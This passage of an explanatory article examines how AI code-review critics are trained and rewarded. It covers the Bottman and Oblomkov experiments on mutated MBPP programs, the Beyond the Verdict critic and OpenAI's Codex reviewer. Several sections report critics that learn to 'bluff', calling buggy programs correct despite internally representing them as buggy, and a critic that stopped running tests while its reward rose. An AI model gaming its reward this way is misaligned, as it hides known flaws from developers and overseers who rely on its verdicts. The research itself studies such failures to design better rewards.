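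Some of the unfixed bugs may not deserve a developer's attention. Paina and colleagues estimate that at the maintainers' current pace, more than two thirds of the valid bugs that agents reported would remain unfixed for at least ten years. A reward based on fixes teaches a critic to ignore such bugs, which may be what users want. But it also teaches the critic to overlook the kinds of bugs that maintainers overlook. Local errors such as wrong arithmetic and faulty comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes, so a critic trained on fixes would get less credit for the kind of bug that models are good at spotting.

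Labels can also list a bug that the change doesn't contain. Paina and colleagues checked a sample of 100 bugs from their list by hand and rejected 12. *ReDef* (2025) cites error rates of 14–50% in earlier datasets for predicting software defects and reports 8% in its own. If a sound change has such a label, a critic that correctly calls it clean earns 0.

Other ways of labelling flaws also miss some. Planted bugs have known locations, but the surrounding work may contain other flaws, and *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) counts a correct report of one as a false positive. In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) had experts list the issues in 50 pull requests, and each new pass found real issues that the previous one had missed. The final list still omitted 41 concerns, each raised independently by at least three review tools.

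Even an official fix is an imperfect standard for correct code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude models raised 27 apparent false alarms by rejecting patches labelled correct. In 18 of these cases, the reported defect was real but the official fix had it too. Another six reports described other real defects, and only one described a defect that certainly didn't occur. Some of the real defects concerned behaviour that the task hadn't asked anyone to change.

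*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) reports how many known defects a reviewer finds but not its precision, because a comment that matches no known defect may still be valid. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) puts correct reports of unlisted defects in a separate category, "Valid Suggestions". Its results also show why a reviewer needs a test against known defects, since Google's Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78.0% of the time but found only 8.1% of the known defects.

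A training reward could borrow the separate category. A second model would check each unmatched report, as DeepSeek's meta-verifier does for proofs, and the reward would exclude confirmed reports from the precision calculation. A critic would then lose no reward for finding a real bug that nobody had fixed. But it would also avoid the current penalty for any invented bug that the second model accepted.

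## How much to pay for a "correct" verdict: an experiment with mutated programs

Running the code could expose some of the bugs that SWE-check's labels miss, but passing tests rarely proves that a change is free of bugs. As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, testing every input proves a function correct if the number of possible inputs is finite, but few programs that need a reviewer are that limited.

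A critic can support a bug report with a certificate, meaning evidence that a program can check, such as a counterexample. It usually has no comparable evidence for a "correct" verdict. These verdicts still need some reward, or training gives the critic no incentive to issue them. Bottman and Oblomkov studied how large this reward should be relative to the reward for a proven bug. They trained small critics on Python programs with planted bugs, then ran most of their further experiments on a logic task.

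### The programs and the reward

The programs came from MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python problems with reference solutions and tests. Bottman and Oblomkov generated mutants, which are copies of a reference solution with a change in one place, such as a swapped comparison, a constant that is off by one or a missing condition. They kept a mutant only if it failed at least one test and the reference solution passed them all, which left 7,358 mutants. One problem asks for the nth term of an arithmetic progression:

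```python
# reference solution
def tn_ap(a, n, d):
    tn = a + (n - 1) * d
    return tn

# mutant
def tn_ap(a, n, d):
    tn = a + (n - 2) * d
    return tn
```

The critic sees the specification and one of the two versions. It answers CORRECT or BUGGY, and with BUGGY it has to give a counterexample as a single function call. For the mutant, `tn_ap(1, 5, 2)` works because the reference returns 9 and the mutant returns 7. A counterexample is valid if the reference runs on it without an error and the program under review returns something else, crashes or takes too long.

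| Program | CORRECT | BUGGY, counterexample works | BUGGY, counterexample fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy | b | r | 0 |
| Correct | b | Cannot happen | 0 |

Bottman and Oblomkov call it a bluff when a critic answers CORRECT on a buggy program. They had tests that would have exposed every bluff, but deliberately left them out of the reward. Each mutant thus stands for a program whose bug the available tests miss.

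The check on counterexamples also has a gap, because it doesn't test whether an input is valid. The call `tn_ap(1, -3, 2)` is for the minus-third term, which doesn't exist, but the procedure would accept it because the two versions return different values (−7 and −9). On programs like these, a critic could earn the full reward for a failure on an input that the specification rules out.

The training set had 11,076 prompts, half with mutants and half with reference solutions. Bottman and Oblomkov first fine-tuned two critics, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct (about 3 billion parameters) and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct (3.8 billion), on about a thousand examples of correct and buggy programs. Qwen then reported a bug in 66% of the held-out mutants and accepted 80% of the correct programs. Phi's figures were 65% and 74%. When the models tried to prove a bug in a mutant, Qwen's counterexamples worked 73.5%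 of the time and Phi's worked 70.8% of the time.

### When a bluff earns more than an attempt

The break-even rule for clean verdicts says that trying to prove a bug earns more on average than bluffing when p · r exceeds b, where p is the chance that the counterexample works. In the code experiments, b was 0.3. At the Qwen model's success rate of 0.735, an attempt earns as much as a bluff if r is 0.41, twice as much if r is 0.82, and three times as much if r is 1.22. Setting r equal to b would favour bluffing unless every counterexample worked.

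Suppose the critic answers eight times on one mutant, with four bluffs and four attempts, three of which work. If a proven bug earns 0.3, the group's average reward is 0.26. Each bluff then earns 0.04 more than the average, and the attempts earn on average 0.04 less because one failed. GRPO therefore makes bluffing more likely on this program. If a proven bug earns 0.82, each bluff earns 0.16 less than the group's average, and the attempts earn on average 0.16 more.

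Bottman and Oblomkov left out GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation. Including it would change the break-even point. If r is only slightly above b, a group in which every attempt works has a very small standard deviation, so the division produces a large update in favour of attempts. They calculate that on one version of their logic task, this would lower the break-even point to about r = b, or a ratio of 0.77. They did not train a model with the division, so a team using standard GRPO shouldn't assume that its threshold is 1.

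They tested the rule in seven conditions. Four used the logic task, two used code, and one let a model answer "I don't know" to grade-school mathematics problems for a guaranteed reward. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest verdict on at most 20% of the relevant items. On code, both models collapsed at a ratio of 0.95.

### How correct programs make the critic bluff

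The comparison of p · r with b applies only to the buggy half of the training set. On a correct program, CORRECT gets a reward of 0.3 and BUGGY gets nothing, so every update favours CORRECT. Because the critic uses the same two verdicts for all programs, part of this shift towards CORRECT carries over to the buggy ones.

Bottman and Oblomkov derive a condition for an update to make the critic report more bugs. For the code task it is:

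p̃ · r / b > 1 + κ

κ = s · W_correct / W_buggy

κ (kappa) measures the influence of the correct programs. If h is the probability that the critic calls a program buggy, each W is the sum of h · (1 − h) over the programs of that kind. A program contributes 0.25 if the critic is evenly split on it, and nothing if it always gets the same verdict, because its GRPO groups then never contain both verdicts. The success rate p̃ is p with each program weighted by h · (1 − h).

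The factor s measures how far an update on a correct program shifts the verdict on buggy ones, relative to an update on another buggy program. It would be 0 if the critic adjusted its verdicts on the two kinds of program independently, and 1 if every update shifted its verdicts on all programs equally. Using the models' gradients, Bottman and Oblomkov estimated s to be 0.89 for Qwen and 0.99 for Phi. Since the two W values were nearly equal, κ was close to s, at 0.92 for Qwen and 0.98 for Phi. An attempt therefore had to earn about twice as much as a bluff for bug reports to increase from the start. In terms of the ordinary success rate p, the required ratio was about 2.1.

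At a ratio between 1 and 2.1, the critic should first report fewer bugs. But as it comes to answer CORRECT on nearly all the correct programs, W_correct shrinks and those programs influence training less. If the critic still makes some attempts at that point, they receive more reward than bluffs and become more common again. The table shows the share of held-out mutants in which the Qwen model reported a bug.

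| Training step | Ratio 0.95 | Ratio 1.25 | Ratio 1.25, mutants only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| 10 | 22% | 26% | 92% |
| 20 | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| 30 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 60 | 0% | 1% | – |
| 80 | 0% | 32% | – |
| 100 | 0% | 39% | – |

The runs at 0.95 and 1.25 look similar for the first 60 steps, but only the one at 1.25 recovered. These figures record the critic's single most likely answer, so at 0% it could still make an occasional attempt when sampling several answers in training. It must have done so at 1.25, or there would have been nothing to reinforce. Phi behaved similarly at 1.25, falling to 7% and reaching 49% after 200 steps. Three of the code runs at lower ratios lasted only 30 steps, too few to tell a lasting collapse from a dip. The runs at 0.95 lasted 100 steps and are better evidence for the threshold.

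### Training without correct programs

In the run shown in the last column of the table, Bottman and Oblomkov removed the correct programs from the training set, which makes κ zero. The dip disappeared, as their formula predicts, but the critic also stopped recognising correct work. It accepted 80% of the correct held-out programs before this training, 42% after 10 steps, 2% after 20 and none after 30.

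The critic called everything buggy, even though the reward still required a working counterexample for every bug report and the earlier fine-tuning had included correct programs. In this run the verdict BUGGY was never wrong, and the average reward was 25% higher for an attempt than for a bluff, so updates favoured BUGGY on every kind of program the critic saw. When a counterexample failed, the critic lost the reward for that answer but got no evidence that a program might have no bug. Checking every bug report therefore does not remove the need to include correct programs in the run.

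Mirror-Critique's critics also drifted towards "false" on unbalanced data, but in this experiment all the training programs were buggy, and the change took only 30 steps. The change was also more extreme than the over-editing by Zhan and colleagues' repair model, which still left some correct programs unchanged. This result comes from a single run, in which each batch also contained about twice as many buggy programs as in the mixed runs.

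### When a proven bug earns too much

Updates on buggy programs also affect correct ones, where they make false alarms more likely. Below a certain ratio, the correct programs' own updates are strong enough to counteract this. Bottman and Oblomkov call that ratio the ceiling:

p̃ · r / b = 1 + W_correct / (s′ · W_buggy)

The factor s′ measures how much an update on a buggy program shifts the verdict on correct programs, relative to an update on another correct program. It was 1.08 for Qwen and 0.93 for Phi, so the ceiling on the ratio, expressed in terms of p, is about 2.15 to 2.2. Bug reports increase from the start only when the ratio is above 2.1, so only a narrow range of ratios avoids both the initial dip in bug reports and the extra false alarms.

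The table shows the results at the end of training, after 200 steps for Phi at 1.25 and 100 steps for all other runs.

| Ratio | Qwen: mutants called buggy | Qwen: correct programs accepted | Phi: mutants called buggy | Phi: correct programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 1.6 | – | – | 58% | 86% |
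| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At a ratio of 2, the models accepted about as many correct programs as before training. At a ratio of 3, they rejected about half of the correct programs. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't test any ratios between 2 and 3, so these runs are consistent with a ceiling near 2.2 but don't show exactly where it is. Each row is also based on one run per model.

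A simpler calculation gives almost the same ceiling without any gradients. Suppose a critic estimates that a program is buggy with probability f. CORRECT earns b whether or not the program has a bug, while BUGGY earns p · r on average if it has one and nothing if it doesn't. BUGGY is the better answer when:

f > b / (p · r)

The right-hand side is 1 divided by the ratio. At a ratio of 1.25, the critic should call a program buggy only if it puts the probability of a bug above 80%. The threshold falls to 50% at a ratio of 2 and 33% at a ratio of 3. Half of the training programs were buggy, so a critic that couldn't distinguish buggy programs from correct ones would get the most reward at any ratio above 2 by calling every program buggy. If 80% of the programs were buggy, the same would be true at any ratio above 1.25. The right ratio therefore depends on the mix of training data as well as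 on the critic's skill. These thresholds are rough, because a critic that is unsure whether a bug exists is probably also less likely to write a working counterexample.

On this reading, the ratio determines how sure the critic has to be before it reports a bug. The results fit, since both models report more bugs and accept fewer correct programs as the ratio rises. The calculation also suggests that the low figures at 1.25 may not rise much with more training, because the critic has to be 80% sure before it reports a bug. Bottman and Oblomkov describe these runs as still recovering when training ended, but Phi's share stayed between 36% and 49% for its last 100 steps.

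The models' ability to tell buggy programs from correct ones improved little. The two shares averaged 73% for Qwen before training, 76.5% at a ratio of 2 and 69% at a ratio of 3. For Phi, the averages were 69.5%, 72% and 69.5%. Each share has a standard error of up to 2.7 percentage points, so even the gains at a ratio of 2 could be partly chance. The counterexamples did improve at a ratio of 2, where the share that worked rose from 73% to 80% for Qwen and from 71% to 77% for Phi.

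For a reviewer of everyday code, a lower ratio may be preferable. In the earlier example of 1,000 code changes, 100 of them buggy, the Qwen model's rates imply that it would catch 74 bugs and raise 189 false alarms at a ratio of 2, and catch 93 and raise 495 at a ratio of 3. At 1.25, it would catch 39 bugs and raise 27 false alarms, so more than half of its reports would be right. Bottman and Oblomkov count the 1.25 run as the least honest of the three because their measure of honesty covers only buggy programs.

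### Checked certificates and random pay

Bottman and Oblomkov studied how training changes the success rate, using a 3-billion-parameter model and a logic task. The model reads some facts and rules and decides whether a statement follows from them. Suppose the facts are p1 and p2, one rule derives p3 from p1 and p2, and another derives p4 from p6. Then p4 doesn't follow, because p6 isn't a fact and no rule derives it.

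In this task, both verdicts can be certified, "derivable" by a proof and "underivable" by a complete list of everything that can be derived (here p1, p2 and p3). When only valid certificates earned reward, the model gave the honest verdict on at least 90% of underivable items throughout. To imitate code, the two researchers then also gave a reward of 0.6 for answering "derivable" without a valid proof. That answer corresponds to CORRECT, and "underivable" with a list corresponds to BUGGY with a counterexample.

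Some runs that started with a ratio slightly below 1 moved towards bluffing and then recovered, because practice had raised the model's success rate p and therefore the ratio. A run can recover only if the ratio passes 1 before the model stops making attempts, which is the race in the title *Honesty Is a Race*.

Control runs tested whether checking the certificates made the difference. In these runs, the answer "underivable" earned r at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate, whether or not its list was valid. The random and checked rewards had the same average at the start, but better lists raised only the checked reward.

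At an initial ratio of 0.95, all four runs with checked lists ended with honest verdicts on 68–85% of underivable items, compared with 1% or less in all four runs with random rewards. In the checked runs, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which increased the ratio to about 1.06. Across all nine matched pairs that started below 1, five of the checked runs ended at least 60% honest and none of the random ones did. Checking prevented collapse only in runs that started close to the threshold, and at 0.80 the checked runs collapsed too.

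Random rewards did not always stop honest verdicts. At 1.07, a run with random rewards still gave honest verdicts on 87% of underivable items at the end. But its lists were no better than at the start, with a success rate of 0.77, compared with 0.86 in the matching checked run. Similarly, rewarding bug reports without checking them could keep a critic reporting bugs without improving its evidence.

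Bottman and Oblomkov did not try random rewards on code, and neither code model recovered from a ratio below 1. The code models were also bluffing on about a third of the mutants at the start, while the model in the easier version of the logic task started almost completely honest.

### Generous, then cut

If practice raises the success rate, a model should be able to stay honest at a lower reward. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore propose starting training with a high r and lowering it later. By then, the model makes better attempts and has settled on the right verdict for the other items, so the early dip should not recur. They would lower r only if the ratio, recalculated with the model's new success rate, stays above 1.

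They tested this schedule on two versions of the logic task, one requiring proofs two levels deep and the other three. On the easier version, they trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the reward r to a level that would have given the original model a ratio of 0.95. Because the trained model succeeded more often, its ratio was 1.06, and it stayed 89–99% honest. Models trained at the lower reward from the start fell to between 6% and 48% honest before they recovered.

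On the harder version, the researchers rewarded only valid certificates during the generous phase, then trained three runs at a reward corresponding to an original ratio of 0.92. These runs never fell below 67% honest and ended at 78–82%. Three runs without the generous phase fell to 4–15% honest and ended at 20–47%.

The schedule is untested on code, where a generous phase at a ratio of 3 would exceed the ceiling and cause many false alarms. A ratio of 2 would avoid that but gain little. At this ratio the Qwen model's success rate rose from 0.735 to about 0.80, so r could end up only about 8% below its original break-even value.

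### What collapsed models still represent

A critic that calls a buggy program correct may not have detected the bug, or it may represent the program internally as buggy and still call it correct. To find out which happened on the easier version of the logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. They fitted the probe before reinforcement learning, when it could tell derivable from underivable items with 99% accuracy, and applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models.

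Given one derivable and one underivable item, the probe still ranked the pair correctly 92–99% of the time. But the underivable items' scores had moved towards "derivable", so the probe's original cutoff misclassified 55–98% of them, in line with the models' answers. The collapse had shifted the scores without erasing the difference between the two kinds of item, which is the evidence for calling these answers bluffs.

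The probe reads activations at only one position, the end of the prompt, and Bottman and Oblomkov did not run this test on code. Before reinforcement learning, the code models already accepted about a third of the mutants, in many cases probably because they failed to detect the bug. So it is unclear how much information a collapsed code critic still has about the programs it accepts.

### Using tests to check "correct"

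In practice, teams often have tests that catch many bugs, and they can use these tests to withhold reward when a critic wrongly calls a program correct. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a 35-billion-parameter critic this way on solutions to competitive-programming problems. The critic can run code but can't see the official tests. It either accepts or rejects each solution. When it rejects one, it describes the fault and writes a generator, a short program that prints an input meant to break the solution.

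| Critic's answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Accepts, and the official tests agree | 1.00 |
| Rightly rejects, but gives no working generator | 0.05 |
| Rightly rejects, and the generator runs | 0.10 |
| Rightly rejects, and the generator prints a legal input | 0.20 |
| Rightly rejects, and the input breaks the solution | 0.95 |
| As above, and names the right type of failure | 1.00 |

The critic gets no reward for accepting a solution that fails the tests, so it gains from accepting a buggy solution only if the tests miss the bug. The procedure also checks whether an input is legal, unlike the check on MBPP counterexamples.

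Only 15% of the training solutions were correct, but the reward for a bare rejection was so small that the critic could gain little by rejecting everything. When Deng and colleagues rewarded only the verdict, the critic almost stopped testing the solutions. Its average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 to less than one, and its accuracy on validation data stayed at 56–58% while its training reward rose.

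With the full reward, the critic broke 62.7% of faulty solutions, up from 40.6%. Its verdict accuracy on a separate set of 900 solutions rose from 71.4% to 87.4%. Two thirds of that set were faulty, so a critic that rejected every solution would have scored 66.7%.

The team also tried subtracting 0.5 for accepting a faulty solution. On the harder problems, the share of accepted solutions that were correct rose slightly, from 77.8% to 81.0%. But the critic accepted only 62.9% of the correct solutions, compared with 76.7% in a matching run without the penalty, and the team left the penalty out of the final critic.

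A working counterexample proves that a solution is faulty, but not that the critic has diagnosed the fault correctly. The reward doesn't depend on whether the diagnosis is correct, so three competitive programmers checked 400 of the critic's diagnoses by hand. Among solutions that compiled, 71.6% of the correct diagnoses came with a working counterexample, compared with 10.3% of the wrong or empty ones. A working counterexample is therefore good evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

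Bugs that the official tests miss bring back the problem of the unchecked verdict. One of the test sets contains 1,046 faulty submissions that passed the standard tests before other programmers found inputs that broke them. If such a program appeared in training with tests that missed its bug, accepting it would earn 1.00, while a working counterexample would earn about 1.10, including a bonus of 0.10. By Bottman and Oblomkov's rule, attempting a counterexample would be worthwhile only if it succeeded more than 91% of the time. The trained critic rejected 83% of these submissions and found working counterexamples for 51%, so only about 61% of its rejections came with one. On programs of this kind, the reward would therefore favour bluffing. Updates on programs whose bugs the tests do catch have the opposite effect, which may be why the critic still rejected most of these submissions.

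## OpenAI's Codex reviewer: putting precision first in daily use

A developer who gets a bug report from a critic has to spend time checking whether it is true. OpenAI's stated aim for the code reviewer in Codex, its coding agent, takes that time into account, unlike any of the rewards described so far.

Trębacz and colleagues described the reviewer in December 2025. OpenAI trained it as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5 models tuned for programming, so the same model writes code and reviews it. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company, and by December it reviewed every pull request in OpenAI's own repositories.

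### Reading the repository and running the code

Most earlier reviewers were given only the diff, perhaps with some surrounding code. A reviewer that can search the repository can check whether any caller passes an empty list to the `mean` function from the first example, which the function's code alone doesn't show.

GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI gave it access to the whole repository and let it run code. Since both improved together, the model must have become better at telling real bugs from imagined ones. Training it specifically for code review improved the results further.

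According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), experienced engineers rated review comments on recent commits from popular open-source projects for correctness and importance. Comments by GPT-5-Codex were less likely to be incorrect or unimportant than those by GPT-5, which also found many high-impact problems but raised many false alarms. GPT-5 saw only the diff, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from that of access to the repository.

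CodeRabbit, which sells its own code reviewer, tried GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex in its product. GPT-5-Codex made about 32% fewer comments than GPT-5, and its precision per comment was about 35% higher. These figures imply only about 8% fewer valid comments (0.68 × 1.35 = 0.92), so most of the comments it eliminated were bad ones. GPT-5-Codex passed 64% of 25 hard cases and GPT-5 passed 60%, a difference of one case.

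Trębacz and colleagues say that they trained the reviewer for a higher signal-to-noise ratio, but they don't disclose the reward. They don't say who or what judged whether a comment was correct during training, how many of the training changes were clean, or what reward the reviewer got for leaving a clean change alone. Cognition published its choice of β for SWE-check, but OpenAI hasn't published a comparable weight. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz said that deployment could provide extra training signals, but didn't say whether OpenAI had used any. If the reward depended on developers' responses, the reviewer would learn which comments developers accept, including some that are wrong.

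### When a comment is worth making

Trębacz and colleagues want the expected benefit of a comment to exceed its expected cost to the reader. They express its value as:

value = P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

C_saved is the cost of the bug if nobody reports it, C_verification is the cost of checking the comment, and C_false alarm is the further damage that a wrong comment does. If the comment is correct with probability p, and s, v and c stand for the three costs in that order, it is worth making when:

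p > (v + c) / (s + c)

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm costs another 10.

| Cost of the bug | Confidence needed | Confidence needed if checking were free |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 21% | 14% |
| 10 minutes | 75% | 50% |
| 5 minutes | 100% | 67% |
| 2 minutes | Never worth reporting | 83% |

A bug that would waste an hour is worth reporting if the reviewer is more than 21% confident in it, while one that would waste ten minutes needs more than 75%. The last column follows the earlier rule, c / (g + c), which assumes that a true claim takes none of the reader's time. In practice, the developer spends the five minutes whether or not the comment is right. A nitpick saves so little time that the reviewer needs to be nearly sure of it, and one that saves less time than it takes to check isn't worth making even if it is certainly true. Trębacz and colleagues give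 the example of a typo in a code comment in a personal research notebook.

Checking can take much longer than five minutes. If every check took an hour, as Trębacz's did on her old code, only bugs that would waste more than an hour would be worth reporting.

The rule also depends on the reviewer's confidence being accurate. Suppose it is 80% confident in a set of comments about ten-minute bugs, but only half of them are correct. Under the rule, it would report them all, and on average each comment would take up five more minutes of the developer's time than it saved.

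OpenAI doesn't publish the costs it assumes, and Trębacz and colleagues call their balance of precision and recall an "opinionated guess". Users can adjust that balance. On GitHub, the reviewer reports only issues it ranks P0 or P1, the two highest priorities, according to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*. A team can change which issues qualify by adding instructions to AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read. For example, it can ask the reviewer to treat typos in documentation as P1.

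These instructions can also supply facts missing from the diff. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) gives the example of a cleanup that renames a notification from `rawResponseItem/completed` to `rawResponseItem/done`. The code still compiles, and the notification had been marked as experimental, but another OpenAI product listens for the old name. The repository has a short rule that the reviewer should protect such names.

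In OpenAI's main test of this feature, reviewers with rules found 98% of the violations they were supposed to report, compared with 58.3% for the baseline. OpenAI also tested whether they left clean changes and valid exceptions alone, but Srikanth gives no figure for that. He warns that broad instructions easily create noise, so some of the gain in recall may have come with more false alarms.

### What an accepted comment shows

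The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex writes entirely by itself in the cloud. Of those comments, 46% lead to a code change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. More than 80% of the reactions that users leave on comments are positive.

Suppose the share of comments that led to a change were the reviewer's precision. Under the formula, with the same times of 5 and 10 minutes, comments on human-written code would break even if the real bugs among them would otherwise take up an average of 18 minutes each. For Codex-written code, the figure would be 23 minutes. Many bugs take up more time than that, so even a reviewer that is wrong about half the time could be useful.

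But as with Bugbot's resolution rate, a code change doesn't prove that the comment pointed to a real bug. Developers can ask Codex to make the suggested edit in the same thread, which may take less time than checking whether the edit is needed. The positive reactions cover only comments that someone reacted to, and people who ignore a comment may think less of it than people who react.

Rejected comments are ambiguous too. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), an independent study of CodeRabbit's reviewer, found that developers accepted 36.4% of the tool's reviews, rejected 56.3% and discussed the rest. They rejected 35.8% of the reviews about functional defects as invalid. Another common reason for rejection was that a suggestion didn't fit the project's coding practices, which doesn't make it false. The acceptance rate isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because it also counts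 reviews that led to a new issue ticket instead of a code change.

### A critic for training and a critic for people

Trębacz and colleagues argue that a critic used to train a code-writing model should have different priorities from one whose reviews developers read. In training, they want automated checks to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if the checks are over-sensitive. These checks can use extra information about the task, so they don't have to guess what the developer intended. But a deployed reviewer has to work with incomplete specifications, and developers will stop using it if it raises too many false alarms.

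The extra information available in training is a good reason to build two critics. A training critic can use a hidden test or a fuller specification to check whether a suspected bug is real, so it can report more bugs without raising more false alarms. The case for tolerating false alarms in training is weaker, even though nobody has to read them.

Suppose a training critic rejects a fraction a of correct programs and accepts a fraction m of buggy ones. If an accepted program gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets 0, the average reward is 1 − a for correct programs and m for buggy ones. The difference is 1 − a − m, so false alarms weaken the training signal as much as missed bugs at the same rate. For example, the difference is 0.65 if the critic rejects 30% of correct programs and accepts 5% of buggy ones, and also if it rejects 5% of correct programs and accepts 30% of buggy ones.

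On hard tasks, false alarms can remove the training signal. If only one of eight attempts is correct and the critic rejects all eight, GRPO learns nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a similar loss in mathematics, where rigid answer-checking programs reject many valid answers. Tao and colleagues' repair agents also lost reward when model-written tests rejected their correct patches.

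A better argument for sensitivity applies when the critic makes the systematic errors that *Checking the Checkers* warns about, because a model in training can learn to exploit or avoid them. A critic that always misses one kind of bug is usually worse than one that always objects to a harmless construction. The model can keep writing the missed bug and still earn full reward, whereas it can learn to replace the harmless construction with something else.

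Even so, a code-writing model may learn to avoid false alarms by writing strange code, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that training it too hard to please its critic could make it overly cautious or stylised. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) cites evidence that an imbalance between wrongly rewarded and wrongly rejected answers can cause severe mode collapse, in which a model's outputs lose their variety. Training can therefore tolerate more false alarms than deployment can, but how many depends on how often the model succeeds and whether the false alarms share a pattern. Trębacz and colleagues report no experiment comparing one critic used for both purposes with two separate critics.

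### Treating a clean review as a guarantee

If the reviewer comments on 36% of Codex-written pull requests, the figures for code changes and positive reactions leave out the other 64%. OpenAI could ask engineers to inspect a sample of those to estimate how many contained bugs.

This gap matters more because the writer and the reviewer are the same model. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar response rates for Codex-written and human-written code as a sign that the reviewer works on both. But if Codex started writing bugs it couldn't detect, the reviewer would comment less often, and developers could accept the remaining comments at the same rate.

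The team also tested the reviewer on bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. It found a large share of them even with little computation. But it found fewer in Codex-written code than in human-written code, and its recall on Codex-written code fell faster as the team reduced its thinking budget. The test set did not include any bug that both the earlier reviewer and the people had missed.

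A test at Datadog, which makes system-monitoring software, gives some idea of what the reviewer overlooks. The company reconstructed pull requests that had contributed to past incidents and had Codex review them. OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) reports that engineers responsible for those incidents judged that the feedback would have made a difference in more than ten cases, or about 22%. They did not confirm this for the other 78%.

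These cases were difficult because human reviewers had approved every change. The engineers judging the feedback also knew what had gone wrong, which could have made a vague comment look more useful than it would have been at the time. And since every pull request had contributed to an incident, the result doesn't measure false alarms on sound code. *code review benchmark*, a public comparison of review tools that includes Codex, also can't measure how often a tool correctly leaves a clean change alone, because every pull request in its fixed test set has at least one listed issue.

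Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. In her talk, Trębacz said people were already coming to rely on the reviewer for verification and might assume a thumbs-up meant the code was safe to deploy. Putting precision first makes that assumption riskier, because the reviewer doesn't report bugs when its confidence is too low. On GitHub, it also leaves out bugs it ranks below P1 by default.

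Some versions of the reviewer give an explicit verdict. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* shows teams how to run the reviewer on their own systems. Its prompt calls for a final verdict of "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect", with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The sample GitHub script posts this verdict even when the review has no findings. The format has no option for "no serious problems found", which would describe a clean review more accurately.

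OpenAI recommends the reviewer as an addition to human review. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) makes the same recommendation after a study of 3,109 pull requests. Developers merged 45.20% of the pull requests that had only automated reviewers and 68.37% of those that had only human reviewers. The difference is weak evidence about review quality because people may choose to review pull requests they already expect to merge.

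Counting missed bugs supports the recommendation more directly. Suppose 100 changes each contain a bug, and human reviewers and the critic each catch half of the bugs independently. Together they miss 25. If people stop examining changes that the critic has passed, 50 bugs get through, as many as if the team had never used the critic. Trębacz and colleagues report, without giving figures, that they have seen fewer merged pull requests that later need bug fixes, which suggests that OpenAI has so far avoided this outcome.
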